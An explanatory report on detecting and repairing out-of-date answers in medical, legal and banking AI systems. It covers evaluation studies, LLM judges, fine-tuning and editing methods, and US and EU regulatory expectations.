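*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could find out-of-date statements before the authority publishes a new version. The test used Onkopedia, the guideline collection of the cancer and blood-disease societies in German-speaking countries.

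In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro listed suspected errors in 28 guidelines that medical societies had updated in 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini-high then filtered the list, and the researchers checked what remained. The models found a median of 16.5 language and formatting errors per guideline, along with several errors that could confuse doctors. One guideline called a maintenance therapy "off-label" (outside its approved uses) although regulators had recently extended the approval. Another had a mistake in a formula for scoring leukaemia patients' risk.

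The check cost less than $0.50 per guideline and took 10 to 15 minutes of human time. However, nobody reread all 28 guidelines in full, so the number of errors that the models missed is unknown. The outdated approval is only one example, so it can't show how well models detect outdated information in particular.

The other experiment tested whether models could predict an update. In August 2025, the same two models received the 2021 guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer, and searched the web for evidence that should change it. In October, the societies published their revision with 30 substantive changes. With partial matches counted as half, o4-mini-high predicted 40% of the changes and Gemini 36.7%. Neither predicted any of the four changes to radiotherapy.

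The models also proposed changes that the societies did not make. They presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as standard treatment in Germany, and o4-mini-high cited 12 studies that do not exist. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Still, a hospital that relied on such predictions would have missed most of the revision and tested its assistant against some rules that never existed. For now, models are more useful for checking a document than as a substitute for monitoring the authority for changes.

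### When the judge is out of date

Sorting thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so most of these studies use a language model as the judge. These judges agree with experts fairly well. Kumar and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.74 between their judge and two experts, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the ChronoEvo study, GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians' joint verdict on full incorporation for 85% of answers, about as often as the two clinicians agreed with each other (88%).

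Agreement may be lower when answers are more likely to be out of date, which is when it matters most. In the German legal study, kappa was 0.73 to 0.81 for answers based on date-restricted retrieval, but only 0.59 to 0.64 for answers from memory or web search, which were more likely to be out of date.

One possible reason is that the judge's knowledge is outdated too. A judge that learned the 2011 bank guidance might mark "no fixed interval" as wrong, even when given the correct answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 models for this kind of failure. They replaced the reference answers to general-knowledge questions. For a question about a goalkeeper, the reference might change from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann, or to someone who never played football. The judge then had to mark answers by the new reference, even if it contradicted what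 the model had learned.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27 to 49 percentage points with random replacements and by 8 to 22 points with plausible ones. It often rejected answers that matched the reference exactly. GPT-5's accuracy never fell by more than 3 points. A superseded rule is probably closer to the plausible replacements, since the old and new versions both look reasonable.

The problem was smaller for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change. Rules can change, but one that stood for 15 years, like the bank guidance, may behave more like a permanent fact. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference helped only partly. Asking it to reason step by step reduced errors when the replacements were plausible but often increased them when they were random.

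It is uncertain whether newer judges still have this bias. GPT-5's results suggest that they largely do not. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that stronger models may be more prone to it, but bases this on how GPT-5.2 handled conflicting information in tasks other than grading.

An operator can reduce the risk by giving the judge both versions of the rule, with their dates, and asking which version the answer matches rather than whether the answer is right. The operator should also test the judge on answers whose type is already known, such as the five in the bank example.

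Even a good judge makes enough mistakes to distort the measured rate of stale answers when that rate is low. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers are stale, and the judge catches 27 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 970. It flags about 76 answers in total, and nearly two-thirds of them are false alarms. Experts should therefore check every flagged answer if they can, plus a random sample of the rest to look for stale answers the judge missed.

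### Tests of systems in use

The closest published example of testing a live assistant on changed rules is an external evaluation by Kumar and colleagues. They put their test questions to ASCO's Guidelines Assistant, which is available to doctors. Some questions named an outdated standard alongside the current recommendation and a plausible wrong alternative. The assistant's answers to these questions were fully correct 13.3% of the time, compared with 59.3% for SentryLine.

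The other 86.7% of answers were not necessarily stale. The assistant scored only 20.0% on plain factual questions and 8.3% on questions written for patients, so it did badly whether or not the question involved an old rule. The researchers describe the assistant's design as conservative, and incomplete answers did not count as fully correct. The researchers also built the competing system and the test.

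The benefit of SentryLine's date checks is also uncertain. On the same type of question, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 56.5% without documents, almost as much as SentryLine with the same model. With DeepSeek-R1, an ordinary keyword search scored 62.0%, compared with 50.9% for SentryLine. These questions named the outdated standard, which may have made them easier by alerting the model to a change. This is another reason to include questions that do not mention the outdated standard.

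No hospital, insurer, bank or software vendor appears to have published how often its own assistant gives out-of-date answers or how long it takes to correct them, though some may measure this privately. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review, found that only nine of its sources had evaluated their methods in live use. Of the 50 sources on generative AI, 33 were websites for monitoring tools. Vendors' claims that many companies use a tool do not show that it detects errors accurately.

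*Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) recommends that hospitals monitor abilities that a model uses in many tasks, rather than each task separately. Choosing the right version of a rule could be one such ability, and a failure on drug labels would then prompt a check on vaccine schedules. This could save effort, but testers would still need to ask about individual changes, because an assistant that handles dates well will still give the old answer if nobody has supplied the new text.

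### When authorities disagree

A test question has a single correct answer only if it names the authority whose guidance applies. In October 2025, the OCC announced that its guidance did not require banks with up to $30 billion in assets to validate their models every year, and that it would not criticise such a bank merely for how often it validated them. The Federal Reserve's letter, which called for an annual review, remained in place until April 2026. For about six months, a small bank could therefore get different advice depending on its supervisor.

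The test record for each question should name the authority, the type of organisation and the period in which the answer holds. Otherwise, the judge could mark an answer as superseded when it correctly states another authority's current rule. Where two authorities conflict, as with the American childhood vaccine schedules, staff can write one question about each and a third that names neither. A good answer to the third would mention the disagreement.

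### When someone patches the test questions

A vendor that knows the test questions can correct the answers one at a time. For example, it might tell the assistant that banks no longer need to review models annually. The assistant would then pass the retest, but its document collection would still contain the 2011 letter, and it would give outdated answers about anything else the new guidance changed.

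The sampling arithmetic also fails here, because sixty correct answers to questions whose answers the vendor has already fixed provide almost no evidence about other questions. The operator should therefore keep some questions secret and write new ones for each retest, using different facts and covering other parts of the same revision. For the bank guidance, the operator could ask whether a spreadsheet that only does simple arithmetic counts as a model, since the 2026 definition explicitly excludes such spreadsheets.

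The paired question about the older period tests for the opposite mistake, which is applying newer guidance to a time before it took effect. An assistant with the added instruction might tell an auditor that a bank had no annual review to complete in 2024, even though the 2011 guidance still applied then.

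## Updating a model after the rules change

When a model fails a test on a changed rule, its operator has to choose a repair. Some repairs take minutes and change one number or sentence. Others take months and can change the model's behaviour on subjects the new rule does not affect.

### Repairing a prediction model

A hospital or lender has five main options.

| Remedy | What it changes | New outcomes needed | What can go wrong |
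|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the model off | Staff no longer see its scores | None | Staff lose whatever benefit the model still had |
| Change the alert threshold | Who triggers an alert | None, if staff know how far the risks have moved | The displayed risks stay wrong |
| Shift the intercept | All risks move up or down together | Some | Errors that differ between groups remain |
| Refit the slope as well | How far apart the risks are | More | The result is unstable if data are scarce |
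| Retrain fully | Every weight | Most | New errors appear, and old thresholds may no longer fit |

Shifting the intercept and refitting the slope both use this formula:

logit(p_new) = a + b × logit(p_old)

Here p_old is the model's original prediction and p_new is the corrected one. An analyst estimates the intercept a and the slope b from recent patients with known outcomes. To shift only the intercept, the analyst fixes b at 1.

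In the earlier invented example, a new treatment halved the risk of all 10,000 patients, but the model kept predicting the old risks. The table shows both corrections.

| Group | Original prediction | Intercept only (a = −0.79, b = 1) | Both (a = −0.93, b = 0.93) | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 4% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2% |
| Medium risk | 12% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 6% |
| High risk | 30% | 16.3% | 15.2% | 15% |

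For the medium-risk group, logit(0.12) is −1.99. Subtracting 0.79 gives −2.78, which corresponds to a risk of 5.8%. Shifting the intercept makes nearly all of the needed correction here. A hospital that gives a preventive drug at a risk of 10% or more would now correctly give it only to the high-risk group.

The intercept also needs less data than b. After 1,000 new patients, about 45 would have had the event, and the 95% confidence interval for the event rate would run from about 3.2% to 5.8%, clearly below the predicted 9%. The interval for b would run from about 0.6 to 1.3, which is too wide to be useful. With 10,000 patients, it would narrow to between about 0.8 and 1.0.

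If the hospital already knows from a clinical trial that the treatment halves the risk, it can raise its threshold from 10% to 20% on the first day. This selects the right patients, but doctors will still see displayed risks that are twice the true ones.

None of these corrections changes the model's ranking of patients. If doctors treated only the high-risk group and made it the safest of the three, no new threshold or intercept would move its predicted risk below that of the other groups. The hospital would have to retrain the model or switch it off.

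### Why retraining has to wait

Retraining requires records of many patients who were treated under the new conditions and whose outcomes are known. Just after a change, all the labelled records describe the old conditions, so a model retrained on them would reproduce the old predictions. If a hospital retrained on five years of records three months after a change, about 5% of its data would come from the new period. At the same point, a lender that predicts default over 24 months would have no complete outcomes for loans made after the change.

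If only the definition of the outcome has changed, developers can relabel old data and retrain the model immediately. For example, a lender that starts to count loans as defaulted at 60 days overdue instead of 90 can relabel old loans from its dated payment records. This works as long as borrowers do not change their behaviour in response.

Xiong and colleagues argue that hospitals usually cannot retrain models often, because of the cost of expert labelling, the computing required and regulatory hurdles. Their method, ADAPT, could let hospitals retrain less often, but it still needs some labelled data from current patients.

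### Repairing a language model

The operator of an assistant can correct its instructions or documents without the developer's help. Changing what the model has learned takes more work. The times below are rough.

| Remedy | What it changes | Time | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected instruction | Text that accompanies every question | Minutes | The new rule in a sentence or two | Related answers stay out of date |
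| Refreshed document store | The passages that software can find | Hours to days | The new text and its dates | The search returns the old text, or the model misapplies the new one |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the model's weights | Days to weeks | Hundreds or thousands of examples | The model repeats the new rule but does not apply it |
| Editing individual facts | A few weights, or a small added component | Hours to days | A list of corrected facts | Unrelated abilities get worse |
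| New training run | Everything | Months | The developer's full training data | The old rule remains more common in the data |

A corrected instruction works well for a single urgent change, such as the end of the restricted programme for clozapine. Dozens of corrections are hard to manage, because staff have to keep each one current and check that none contradicts another.

Updating the document store covers more questions at once. Prior and colleagues describe STARA, an assistant for surveying statutes, which splits each legal code into provisions and labels them with their defined terms and cross-references. A keyword filter then shortlists provisions, and a language model selects the relevant ones. Operators can add a new law by updating the document store, but the model can still misapply the text.

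### FineTuneBench and commercial fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small set of chosen examples. In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether OpenAI's and Google's paid fine-tuning services could teach a model new facts. For the medical part, they collected 125 real changes in guidance from sources such as UpToDate, a reference service for doctors. They trained each model on 50 questions to which it had not given the updated answer. They then asked the same questions again, along with new ones that described a patient to whom the same change applied.

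| Model | Gives the trained answer | Answers correctly about a patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash | 16% and 26% | 16% and 22% |

In one example, the age for routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, had risen from 60 to 75 for adults without other illnesses. After training, GPT-4o gave the new age when asked for it, but when asked about a healthy 72-year-old woman, it recommended the vaccine because she was over 60.

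The scores may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported the best result from several training lengths, and some questions about patients needed only a yes or no. They mostly used the services' default settings, so more careful tuning might have raised the scores, though small trials with other learning rates did not produce significant improvements.

The study also shows that fine-tuning can cause errors about dates. The researchers trained the models on news from September 2024, then changed the year in each question to a future one, so that the right response was to decline to answer. The three OpenAI models responded correctly only 4% to 10% of the time. One model, asked about the temperature at a baseball game in 2030, gave the temperature at a 2024 game. A model trained on a new tax amount could similarly apply it to the wrong year.

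These models are now old, and newer ones may learn updates better. But commercial fine-tuning is becoming harder to get. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close its self-serve fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost the ability to start new training on 2 July 2026, and active customers will lose it on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models. From January 2027, a hospital that depends on this service will need another way to add guideline changes.

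### Training on contrasts between old and new cancer guidance

Huang and colleagues got more encouraging results in the August 2026 oncology study where they also found MedGUIDE's outdated answer key. They tested whether the form of the training questions affects how well a model learns an update.

The researchers took current recommendations from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American guideline body, and asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, whether each was correct. When the model rejected one, they recorded what it recommended instead and how the two differed. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned these contrasts into patient cases and wrote 2,530 training items in each of four formats:

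- Short-answer questions ask for the current recommendation and the reason for it.
- Multiple-select questions offer a list that contains both current and outdated options.
- Fill-in-the-blank questions leave out the treatment or threshold that matters.
- Matching questions present several related patients and one shared list of answers.

All four formats used the same pool of cases and the same training budget. The researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each format, adjusting only a small set of added weights. They compared these copies with the untrained model, two retrieval systems and two methods for editing facts.

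The main test, SEER-Bench, has 1,992 cases from a US cancer registry. For each one, the model must work out a missing part of the patient's cancer stage, which describes how far the disease has spread. A second test, HealthBench Professional, uses real conversations with clinicians to check whether the update damaged the model's general medical ability.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct stage | Correct stage and reasoning | HealthBench score |
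|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 57.6% | 50.7% | 0.247 |
| Matching questions | 64.8% | 59.6% | 0.263 |
| Short answers | 62.7% | 52.1% | 0.253 |
| Multiple select | 61.7% | 55.1% | 0.243 |
| Fill in the blank | 61.5% | 50.9% | 0.237 |
| Basic retrieval | 59.6% | 47.2% | 0.177 |
| CARE (retrieval) | 60.0% | 52.0% | 0.195 |
| RECIPE (editing) | 63.8% | 49.2% | 0.099 |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 57.9% | 48.0% | 0.087 |

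Matching questions worked best, outperforming each of the other three formats by a statistically significant margin on both staging measures. They also worked best with Llama-3.1-8B and with Qwen models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The trained 4-billion-parameter model came close to GPT-5.4, which scored 65.1% for the correct stage without that training.

Two further experiments help explain the result. Each matching question contains 2.7 patients on average, so the researchers gave the other formats more items until the number of patients was equal. This took about 2.7 times as much training text, and the other formats still scored lower. Accuracy also fell to 62.5% when the researchers grouped unrelated patients in the matching questions, so comparing similar patients seems to matter.

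#### How much of the gain comes from updated knowledge

The "old" answers in this study came from the untrained model, and the researchers did not require them to match an earlier guideline, so some were probably ordinary mistakes. Matching questions raised accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on cases where the staging rules had changed in at least three successive revisions, but also by 6.3 points on most of the remaining cases. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from better staging in general.

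The registry records also end in 2023, before new lung-cancer staging rules took effect in January 2025. Doctors checked every case against current guidance, but the test may contain few cases that depend on the newest rules.

#### Side effects of editing and retrieval

Editing methods try to change particular facts without retraining the model. AlphaEdit alters weights in five of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers, while RECIPE stores each change as a short learned prompt. RECIPE ranked second at giving the correct stage, but it reduced the model's HealthBench score by 60%. AlphaEdit reduced the score by 65% and hardly improved staging. The same pattern appeared with Llama-3.1-8B. Testing only the edited facts would have missed most of this damage.

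Retrieval also lowered the HealthBench score, by 28% in the basic version. That version supplied the three closest passages with each question and told the model to use them, which may have made its answers worse when the passages were irrelevant. Unlike the damage from a bad edit, this problem disappears when the operator switches retrieval off.

Changing one fact in a model can also affect its knowledge of others. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) fine-tuned models on deliberately altered facts and measured the effect on other facts. For each altered fact, it used 150 questions about the new version, plus 500 about other subjects to protect the model's existing knowledge. Teaching a model one isolated fact can therefore take far more material than a statement of that fact.

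Santosh and Vuong (2025) argue in *LexTempus* that model editing suits law poorly because courts often reinterpret a rule gradually instead of replacing one clear statement with another. Editing is better suited to a new tax amount, but the edited model still has to use the amount correctly in calculations and connect it with the right year.

### Why the old rule should stay available

A model that has lost the old rule cannot help with cases the rule still governs. Huang and colleagues give the example of a lung cancer patient whose 3.5-centimetre tumour has spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the centre of the chest, on the same side as the tumour, but no further. Under the American staging rules this was stage IIIA until the end of 2024, and drug treatment followed by surgery was an expected option. Since January 2025 it has been stage IIIB, for which doctors more commonly use chemotherapy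 with radiotherapy. An auditor who judged a 2024 operation by the new stage could wrongly conclude that the surgeon had made a mistake.

Earlier tax years and reviews of a bank's past conduct still depend on the old rules, so an operator should add an end date to the old document instead of deleting it. A corrected instruction should state when the new rule begins.

An update should also leave unaffected answers unchanged. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, a guideline changed its definition of who is at high risk of liver cancer, but the advice for a man with cirrhosis and normal test results was still to repeat the tests in six months. A model that changed its answer would have applied the update too broadly.

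### Forgetting and separate components for each period

Training a model on new material can make it lose what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *ChronosLex* (2024) trained classifiers on legal texts in date order, which risked fitting them too closely to recent law. Methods designed to preserve earlier learning reduced this overfitting across six datasets.

Santosh and Vuong tried to avoid forgetting by giving different periods their own components. Their system, LexTempus, keeps the original language model fixed and adds small trainable modules called adapters:

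1. It trains one adapter on court judgments in date order.
2. When perplexity on new judgments rises well above its recent level, the system stops training that adapter and starts another, which begins as a copy.
3. For each new text, it measures the distance to the material that each adapter learned from, then averages the adapters, giving more weight to closer ones. If the distances are 1 and 3, the weights are 75% and 25%.

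The researchers tested this on 15,729 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 29,856 of the EU's Court of Justice. They measured perplexity (lower is better) on each judgment before training on it.

| Method | Human rights court | EU court |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.22 | 5.28 |
| One adapter | 2.53 | 4.72 |
| LexTempus | 2.46 | 4.65 |
| Replay, favouring recent judgments | 2.45 | 4.63 |

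Replay mixes earlier judgments into the new training data. It did slightly better than LexTempus, but it used 30% more training data and updated the whole model, while LexTempus trained only 0.8% as many parameters. Replay can also reinforce precedents that later judgments have replaced. A single adapter achieved about 90% of LexTempus's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, so most of the benefit came from leaving the original weights unchanged.

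The experiment used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and measured how well the system predicts legal text rather than whether it applies the right rule. LexTempus also chooses adapters by text similarity, not by date, so two disputes with nearly identical facts, one from before an amendment and one from after, could receive almost the same mixture of adapters.

Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained separate language models on two-year portions of text from 2013 to 2024. When a question has a date, the system excludes every model whose training period ends after that date and combines the predictions of the rest. For the German blood sample of March 2017, it would use only models trained on text from before 2017, so it could not apply the police powers introduced that August. This prevents recency bias but not stale answers, because the older models still contribute what they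 learned from superseded rules when the question is about 2024.

*Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts* (2025) applies a similar idea to classifying text in several languages. For questions about rules, a document store with start and end dates is easier to inspect and correct than separate models for each period.

### What to do before the repair is ready

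Until a repair passes its tests, the operator can show users which version of a rule an answer applies. An assistant might state that its clozapine advice follows the May 2025 label, which would prompt a pharmacist to look for a newer one. The software should take this date, and the date the rule took effect, from the stored document rather than the model. Nobody appears to have measured how often such dates lead users to notice that an answer is outdated.

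The assistant can also decline questions on affected topics. Prior and colleagues cite research recommending this when a question goes beyond what a model can know. However, the FinCutBench results showed that some models recognise such questions much better than others, so it is safer for the operator to keep a list of changed rules and have separate software block questions about them.

Declining also has a cost. On the revised medical guidelines, GPT-4o avoided stale answers mainly by leaving many questions unanswered.

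Sending the questions to a person means users can still get an answer, but it can create a lot of work. Suppose a hospital assistant receives 2,000 questions a day, of which 20 concern clozapine. A filter sends 18 of those to a pharmacist, along with 2% of the other questions. The pharmacist would then receive about 58 questions a day, which would take nearly five hours at five minutes each, and two clozapine questions would still reach the assistant. A narrower filter would divert fewer unrelated questions but probably miss more of the relevant ones.

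The pharmacist also needs the new label, because people remember old rules too. The operator can lift the block once the assistant correctly answers fresh questions about both the new rule and the period before it took effect.

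## What medical and banking regulators expect

A hospital, bank or software company may have to check for outdated output, depending on where it operates and what the system is for. Some of the texts in the table are law. In the others, an authority describes good practice or advises its own staff, without creating new duties.

| Text | Legal force | Who it covers | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
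| US model risk guidance, April 2026 | Guidance | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Excluded |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Advice to examiners | Banks that the OCC supervises | Its main subject |
| US medical device law | Law, though change control plans are optional | Makers of medical devices | Only in products that count as devices |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Only if the system's purpose is high-risk |
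| UK model risk principles, in effect since 2024 | Supervisory expectations | Banks that may use their own models to set capital | Not excluded |

### What US banks should monitor

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, and the OCC's Bulletin 2026-13 announce the same guidance, which replaced the 2011 letter on 17 April 2026. It covers models that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, such as credit scores.

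Ongoing monitoring means checking whether a model still performs as expected when products, clients, market conditions or the relevance of its data change. Changes in the law are not on this list, but some would fall under one of its items. For example, the CARES Act made lenders report paused loans as current, which made the payment data in credit files less relevant to default risk.

Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what happened. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of loans will default, and the bank has decided to investigate if the actual default rate exceeds 2.5% for two quarters in a row (invented figures). If that happens, the guidance suggests that the bank consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model. The agencies leave the choice of statistical test, threshold and interval to the bank. They expect the same attention to models bought from vendors,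 even when the vendor keeps the code and training data secret.

The guidance defines a model in a way that excludes software that only follows fixed rules. It therefore doesn't cover a program that rejects any loan above a legal interest cap, although the program will give wrong results as soon as the cap changes.

#### The $30 billion line and the lack of penalties

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It can also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models or do business that is unusual for a community bank. For example, it might be relevant to an $8 billion bank that lends nationwide using its own machine-learning score, but probably not to one of the same size with a few simple models.

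The guidance is not binding on any bank. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that they may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says more narrowly that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. So an examiner could not criticize a bank merely for having no monitoring report, but could act if the bank kept using a failing model to make loans until the losses endangered the bank.

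The scope of that exception depends on what counts as unsafe or unsound. The OCC and FDIC adopted a formal definition on 10 September 2026, along with standards for when examiners may tell a bank to fix a problem, according to Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updates To Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the three agencies to withdraw policy changes that limit examiners' enforcement powers.

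### The exclusion of generative AI

The April guidance excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions such as making a payment. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's machine-learning credit score but not the assistant that tells its staff how to apply lending rules. For systems outside the guidance, the agencies say only that a bank's own risk management should determine the appropriate controls.

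An opinion article in American Banker (2026) objected that this leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI for themselves. It cited a report by Gallagher Re and MIT that found US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and warned that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps. The percentage is weak evidence of the size of the problem because few people used generative AI in 2021, so the number of lawsuits that year was probably tiny.

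American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* takes the opposing view that generative AI changes too fast for a fixed framework, and that banks still have to meet existing risk management expectations and obey the other rules on what they do with AI output. It also argues that banks cannot fully validate a generative model before use, because vendors keep updating it and staff find new uses for it.

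The reply is correct that the exclusion does not exempt banks from other law. If a bank's assistant misleads a customer about a fee, consumer protection law applies whether or not the assistant counts as a "model". But the practical objection remains, because a general instruction to manage risks does not specify how often a bank should test an assistant or what to test it against.

#### The promised request for information

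When the OCC announced the guidance, it said the three agencies planned to ask the public "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The agencies do not appear to have published that request by the end of November 2026. The FDIC has issued a different request, which mentions agentic AI but is about its examinations of banks' information technology.

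Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending, identity checks and sanctions screening. They also asked about client data, vendors and "kill switches" for shutting systems down. By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), the questions had turned to AI agents, including how banks limit, approve and record what the agents do. Neither report mentions examiners asking whether an assistant's answers reflect current rules.

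### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026, when *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is now the federal government's term for AI. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The framework applies to OCC examinations, so it does not cover banks whose only federal supervisor is the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. State bank supervisors published their own AI framework in September.

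In the framework, the OCC (2026) says controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure increase, however technically sophisticated the system is. For example, it says a simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Examiners can use a four-tier scale based on factors such as how reversible a decision is and how freely the system acts. Real-time credit decisions are in the highest tier.

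Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Stale answers are often rare events of this kind. An assistant could answer nearly every question correctly and still give the wrong amount to every customer who asks about one recently changed fee.

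Testing a system once before launch may also not be enough. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists model updates, new prompts and third-party changes as reasons a system's behaviour can shift after validation. It does not list rule changes, because they leave the system unchanged.

#### Errors about fees and rates

The part of the framework most relevant to stale answers covers what banks' systems tell customers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) quotes the OCC's warning about outputs that are "materially inaccurate, misleading, or inconsistent with product terms", including invented statements about fees, rates, account status or policies. The OCC suggests that banks limit what a system may tell customers automatically, require verification where errors matter most, and correct mistakes promptly.

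Suppose a bank lowers its late fee from $35 to $30 on 1 March, but its assistant keeps quoting $35 until 20 March. The quoted fee was once correct but no longer matches the product's terms. The OCC suggests that after such a failure a bank may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each and have someone independently verify that the repair is complete. To do that, the bank would need logs of the conversations and a record of which fee applied on each day.

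The framework creates no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Most of its suggestions describe what a bank "may" or "could" do. Mayer Brown reports one suggestion that a bank may define a system's purpose in terms it can test, rather than as a general description of abilities. For example, a bank could replace "answers questions about fees" with "states the late fee in the schedule in force on the date of the question". This would make it easier to test whether the system reflects rule changes.

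Many banks buy their language models, so vendor rules matter too. Guidance from 2023 covers the whole relationship with a vendor, from selection through ongoing monitoring to the end of the contract. In September 2026 the agencies proposed a less prescriptive replacement, with comments due by 16 November. A bank can still use its contract to require notice of model updates so that it knows when to repeat its tests.

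### Updating a medical device under an agreed plan

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a purpose such as diagnosing or treating disease, unless the law excludes it. A company that wants to change a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness normally has to apply to the FDA again. Under a provision that Congress added to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, the company can instead agree on future changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan:

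1. The company lists the specific changes it expects to make. They must keep the device within its intended use.
2. It describes how it will carry out each change, including the data it will collect, how it will retrain the model, the results the new version must achieve and how users will receive it.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device.
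5. When the company later makes one of the listed changes, it follows the plan and records the results. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another application.

Take software that detects hip fractures in adults on X-rays. The plan might allow retraining when hospitals buy new scanners, provided that the new version finds at least 90% of fractures and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy hips, in 2,000 X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data. A version that finds 92% and wrongly flags 8% could go out under the plan. A version for children could not, because that would change the intended use. (The numbers are invented.)

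Such a plan works better for gradual changes in data than for a new guideline, because the company has to describe the update before anyone knows what the guideline will contain. The company could try to include a narrow rule, such as replacing a diagnostic threshold whenever a named medical society revises it. The FDA would have to accept the rule, and the test data would need labels that follow the new definition. A plan also permits updates without requiring them, so a company can leave an outdated threshold in place unless some other duty requires it to act.

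#### The FDA's questions about performance in use

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked for comments, due by 1 December, on how to measure the performance of AI devices after their release. It was interested in "identifying and managing performance drift", including ways to detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs (quoted in Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). 24x7 reports that the agency named changes in clinical practice as one cause of drift. Such changes could include a revised guideline.

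The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* covers devices that use generative AI, but it imposes no duties. It states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose a change in policy. The request followed a November 2024 meeting of the agency's digital health advisory committee, where participants discussed how to evaluate these devices in practice.

Device makers already have to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. These reports start with a known harm, so they would not reveal an outdated recommendation that a doctor noticed and ignored, or that nobody connected with a patient's injury.

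### Decision-support software outside device law

Much of the software that gives doctors treatment advice is not a device at all. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision-support software falls outside device regulation if it meets all four of these conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records, published studies or clinical guidelines.
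- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

These four conditions are law, and the FDA explains how it interprets them in nonbinding guidance, which it revised in January 2026. The revision relaxed the agency's approach to software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

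The exclusion from medical device regulation can apply to a language model as well as to older software. A hospital assistant that answers a pharmacist's question about clozapine and shows the relevant drug label might qualify. A fracture detector would not, because it analyses images. An assistant that advises patients would not either, because the exclusion covers only support for professionals. Whether a general chatbot counts as a device depends largely on what its developer intends it to do and claims it can do.

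The fourth condition offers limited protection against outdated rules. A pharmacist who sees the old clozapine label can confirm that the advice follows from it, but not that the label is still current.

### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding monitoring rules for systems it classifies as high-risk. These systems include those that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness, but not those that detect financial fraud. Under the Act as adopted, they also include AI in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale.

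The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy. Organisations that use the system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions and report serious problems.

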